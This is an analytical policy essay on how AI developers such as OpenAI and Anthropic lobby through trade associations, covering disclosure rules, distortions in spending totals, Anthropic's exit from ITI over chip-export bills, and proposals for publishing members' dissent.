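When an association hires lobbyists, the law treats the association, not its members, as their client. The lobbyists' registration must name a member only if it contributes more than $5,000 in a quarter to the lobbying and actively helps to plan, supervise or control it. Even then, a link to a public web page that lists the company as a member or contributor is enough, unless the company directs all or most of the lobbying. Outsiders who see only such a list cannot tell which members help run the lobbying.

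The U.S. House of Representatives illustrates the rule with invented associations. A company with a board seat counts as an active participant in an association with 20 members, where lobbying is a large part of the work, but not in one with 1,000 members, where the board only approves the lobbying budget and a committee does the rest. A company that pays $30,000 a month, informally sends the association its legislative priorities and answers questions from the association's lobbyists also doesn't count. A company that wanted to make its position harder to trace could influence an association this way.

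Even complete membership lists would leave OpenAI's position hard to work out, because they would not show which of its associations' positions it shares. Besides belonging to TechNet, ITI and BSA, OpenAI was a partner of the Chamber of Progress in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts* (2025). It also belonged to the Data Center Coalition, as did Anthropic. At least five groups could therefore lobby on AI with OpenAI's money.

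### The EU's register

The EU Transparency Register covers lobbying of the European Parliament, the Council and the Commission. Companies and associations estimate their yearly lobbying costs within a range, identify the laws and policies they try to influence, and list the organisations they belong to. These membership lists make it easier to trace a company to its associations than in the United States. But registrants do not have to disclose their positions, each member's share of an association's lobbying costs or the results of internal votes.

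Commissioners and senior officials also publish their meetings with lobbyists. Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* in early 2024. One pointed out that industry accounted for 77 percent of the registered meetings on AI that top Commission officials held in 2023. This is good evidence of unequal access, but a list of meetings does not show what anyone requested.

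### How dues distort the totals

American rules require an organisation with its own lobbyists to include in its reported lobbying expenses the part of its association dues that pays for lobbying. The association reports its lobbying expenses too, so the same money appears twice. A company that uses only an outside lobbying firm does not file an expense report. The firm reports its fee, and the company's dues appear only within the association's total.

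An invented example shows both effects. Two companies each pay $200,000 in dues that their association spends on lobbying.

| | Actual lobbying money | Amount in the filings |
|---|---|---|
| Company A, with its own lobbyists | $1,000,000 directly and $200,000 in dues | $1,200,000 |
| Company B, which only hires a firm | $300,000 directly and $200,000 in dues | $300,000, reported by the firm |
| Their association | $400,000, all from these dues | $400,000 |

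The three spent $1.7 million in all, but the filings add up to $1.9 million because A's dues count twice. Company B appears to have spent $300,000 when it really spent $500,000. If the association paid half its money to a lobbying firm, that firm would report another $200,000, and the filings would add up to $2.1 million.

A researcher can't simply subtract the dues, because Company A does not have to report them separately. The timing may also differ, because a company counts dues in the quarter it pays them, while an association counts expenses when it incurs them.

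### What 3,570 lobbyists can tell us

In *Generative Influence*, a report for the campaign group Public Citizen, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) counted 3,570 people who reported lobbying the federal government on AI in 2025. These lobbyists made up 26 percent of all 13,699 federal lobbyists, up from 11 percent in 2022. Tanglis and O'Grady searched the House's database for lobbying reports that mentioned AI, self-driving vehicles, data centres or a few related terms such as facial recognition. About 90 percent of the lobbyists counted had mentioned AI itself.

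Someone who spent an afternoon on AI counts the same as someone who worked on nothing else. Tanglis and O'Grady acknowledge that the count also leaves out people who lobbied on data centres but wrote only "energy infrastructure".

Many lobbyists worked for several clients. There were 6,110 pairings of a lobbyist with a client, and companies and their associations accounted for 82 percent of them. Unions, universities, advocacy groups and other organisations made up the rest. The corporate share does not measure opposition to safety rules, because it counts Anthropic's lobbyists together with those of companies that want no rules at all. Most of the corporate lobbying also came from outside the software industry, including from health care, finance and defence companies.

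The table shows the numbers for three developers and three associations. The Business Roundtable represents the chief executives of large American companies.

| Client | Lobbyists who reported work on AI in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Microsoft | 63 |
| Meta | 55 |
| Google | 45 |
| US Chamber of Commerce | 91 |
| ITI | 45 |
| Business Roundtable | 42 |

ITI had as many lobbyists working on AI as Google, one of its members. OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the list of leading clients, which ends at 28 lobbyists, so neither had more than 28. These are counts of people, most of whom probably worked on other subjects too. Spending totals have the same problem because they cover every subject a client lobbies on.

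Nobody can reliably tell which of these lobbyists worked on which safety provision. The form has no category for AI, so lobbyists choose a broader one and describe the AI work in their own words. If four lobbyists file a joint entry on "AI safety, chip exports and data centre permits", one of them may have handled safety alone, or all four may have worked on it. Even if the entry mentions incident reporting, a reader can't tell whether they wanted a deadline of 72 hours, a deadline of 15 days or no deadline at all.

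Estimates in dollars have the same weakness. Bloomberg Government found that lobbying firms earned almost $92 million in the first three quarters of 2025 from work that included AI. This figure overstates AI lobbying because it includes all the revenue from filings that also cover other subjects, and because the search terms included "smart glasses" and "internet of things". It also leaves out what companies and associations spent on their own staff, which makes it too low.

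### Money for elections

Companies can also try to influence who writes the rules. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a committee that can raise unlimited money for election campaigns but can't give it to candidates. As of February 2026, it planned to spend $125 million that year to elect members of Congress who favour lighter AI regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First, a group that backs candidates who want safety rules, as Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) reports.

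The planned $125 million is more than six times Anthropic's gift and exceeds what Bloomberg Government found lobbying firms had earned from AI in nine months. Election spending shows a group's general position more clearly than lobbying reports do, because the group openly supports candidates on one side. But a candidate who favours safety rules may still oppose audits, so outsiders cannot tell from a donation which duties the donor wants.

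### Why did Anthropic leave ITI?

Anthropic left because of three bills on chip exports. The AI OVERWATCH Act would make the Commerce Department notify Congress and allow time for review before approving exports of sensitive chips to hostile countries. The Chip Security Act would require companies to track their AI chips to prevent smuggling. The MATCH Act would press American allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China.

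According to American Compass, a conservative group that backed the bills, the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the first by 42 votes to 2 and the second by 42 to 0. The Senate's draft of the annual defence bill included all three when ITI asked the armed services committees to remove them. Axios reports that ITI thought the bills would damage America's dominance in world markets and called an 18-month review period "an eternity".

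ITI had taken this position before, in September 2025, when it objected to the GAIN AI Act, an earlier measure on chip exports, as "overly broad" (ITI, 2025). Legislators dropped limits on chip sales to China from that year's defence bill.

ITI defended its "broad consensus position" and said its membership was "aligned", but it reported no vote result. Google and OpenAI may have agreed with the letter, objected privately or had no opinion. "Broad consensus" could describe anything from a single dissenter to a sizeable minority. The claim that members were aligned became more accurate after Anthropic left.

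### What can leaving achieve?

A company that leaves stops paying for lobbying it opposes, and legislators no longer have reason to assume that the association speaks for it. A large association usually loses little money when one company leaves. With about 80 companies in ITI, Anthropic would have supplied less than 5 percent of the dues even if it had paid four times as much as each of the others.

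But a company that leaves also loses its say on every other issue. If ITI decides next year what to ask for on audits, Anthropic will not be there to argue for stricter ones, and ITI's position could become weaker as a result, as in the earlier invented example of five members. Threatening to leave may therefore influence an association more than leaving, provided the staff believe the threat and care about losing that member.

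Anthropic's side was close to winning by early December. *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026) reports that Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the chip bills on 3 December. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China in Must-Pass Defence Bill* (Faisal, 2026) reports that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the three bills in the defence bill and that Scott's was the last approval they needed. The final text had not yet appeared.

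There is little evidence that Anthropic's exit made the difference, since the bills were already in the Senate's draft when it left. Three conservative organisations, including Heritage Action, also pressed House leaders to keep the bills, while the White House was among the opponents, according to Semafor. Anthropic's exit may have made ITI's claim to speak for the industry less persuasive, but only the legislators involved know whether this mattered to them.

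The dispute is also weak evidence of how Anthropic would respond to a safety duty. Anthropic does not sell chips and competes with Chinese developers that want to buy them, so the bills could help its business as well as serve its stated concern about security. If Anthropic broke with an association over audits that it would have to undergo itself, that would be stronger evidence that it puts safety first.

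### Exits and reviews over climate policy

Companies have been leaving associations over climate policy for much longer. Apple quit the US Chamber of Commerce in 2009 because the Chamber opposed federal limits on greenhouse gases. Nike gave up its seat on the Chamber's board but stayed a member, which let it show disagreement without losing the other benefits of membership. The Chamber did not endorse a market-based approach to cutting emissions until 2021, so these protests evidently did not change its position quickly.

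Volvo Cars announced in July 2022 that it would leave ACEA, the European carmakers' association, because it wanted to move to electric cars faster than ACEA did. The next year the EU adopted a law to end sales of new combustion-engine cars by 2035, but negotiations had begun before Volvo's announcement. Volvo's exit showed outsiders its position in 2022 but did not commit the company to keeping it, and in 2024 Volvo abandoned its own target of selling only electric cars by 2030.

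Other companies have reviewed their associations and stayed in most of them. In 2019 Shell compared its climate position with those of 19 associations. It left one, the American Fuel & Petrochemical Manufacturers, and stayed in nine others despite some disagreement with them. Unilever published a review of its associations' climate lobbying in 2024.

These reviews require a company to state where it disagrees with the groups it funds, which lobbying reports and membership lists do not. But the company chooses the standard, so a developer that says only that it supports "sensible AI regulation" will find that nearly every association agrees with it.

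A useful review for AI would cover specific provisions, such as audits, incident-reporting deadlines, whistleblower protection and preemption. Anthropic would have to report its disagreement with TechNet over SB 53, and OpenAI would have to say whether BSA's position on frontier rules was consistent with its own request to Congress for mandatory testing. Each company should also report what it did about each disagreement and whether the association's next letter was different.

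### Would publishing dissent help?

Associations could publish how many members supported a position. techUK came close when it disclosed the split among its members over Britain's AI cyber security code. Officials could then give its response a little less weight without knowing any company's name.

The count would have to separate members who approve from those who do not reply. Suppose an association has 80 members, and 12 approve a letter, 3 object and 65 do not reply. Leaders who treat silence as approval could claim the backing of 96 percent of members, although only 15 percent had agreed. The association should also say how many of the supporters develop frontier models, since a letter on outside evaluations means something different if it comes mainly from banks and retailers.

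Publishing the dissenters' names would tell outsiders more, but might make companies less willing to dissent. A company that feared criticism from its customers might want its support for a strict rule on record, while one that opposed a popular rule would prefer a secret vote. Associations could also respond by taking fewer positions or moving the real discussion into informal calls.

A law that forced associations to disclose more about their members would probably be challenged under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of association. But in 2009 a federal appeals court rejected the National Association of Manufacturers' challenge to the rule that associations must name members that fund and actively direct their lobbying. A rule requiring them to disclose internal votes would go further, so that decision does not guarantee that it would survive.

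Legislators can get much of this information without a new law. A committee that receives a letter from an association can ask how the association's members voted and send each frontier developer the same questions about each provision. Companies could refuse to answer, but, as in consultations, the refusal would be informative.

### What the experts recommended

A researcher interviewed for the study by Wei and colleagues called industry consensus "by far the biggest channel of influence", because governments often defer to industry. Two other experts said that large companies may have more control over associations' decisions. A congressional staffer said that associations generally lobbied against any regulation of general-purpose AI.

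Each of these opinions comes from only one or two people and dates from early 2024. The staffer's description fits the campaign against SB 1047 later that year better than the bargaining over SB 53 in 2025. Wei and colleagues did not choose their experts at random, and they approached nobody working for a developer of general-purpose models. Most of the experts did not think industry had already captured American AI policy, although many worried about its influence.

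Wei and colleagues recommend more transparency, but most of their experts doubted that it would be enough. One thought that making lobbyists disclose meetings would help only slightly. Another cited the American lobbying law as an example of effective, strictly enforced transparency. Both could be right, because strict enforcement can make lobbyists' reports accurate even if they leave out what people most want to know.

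Their other proposals would make officials less dependent on industry's account of what is practical. Governments would hire more technical staff and fully fund NIST, and researchers and auditors would have funding from outside AI companies. Independent reviewers could check proposed rules, and public advocates could argue for people who have no lobbyists. For example, if an association claims its members can't report an incident within 72 hours, officials who have handled such incidents could judge the claim themselves.

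One expert wanted civil society involved before officials write a first proposal, because that proposal sets the terms of the later debate. In the drafting of the EU's code, for example, civil society's own workshop came too late for major changes. Wei and colleagues warn that wider participation can slow policymaking on a fast-moving technology. Holding the companies' and civil society's workshops in the same weeks would avoid much of that delay.
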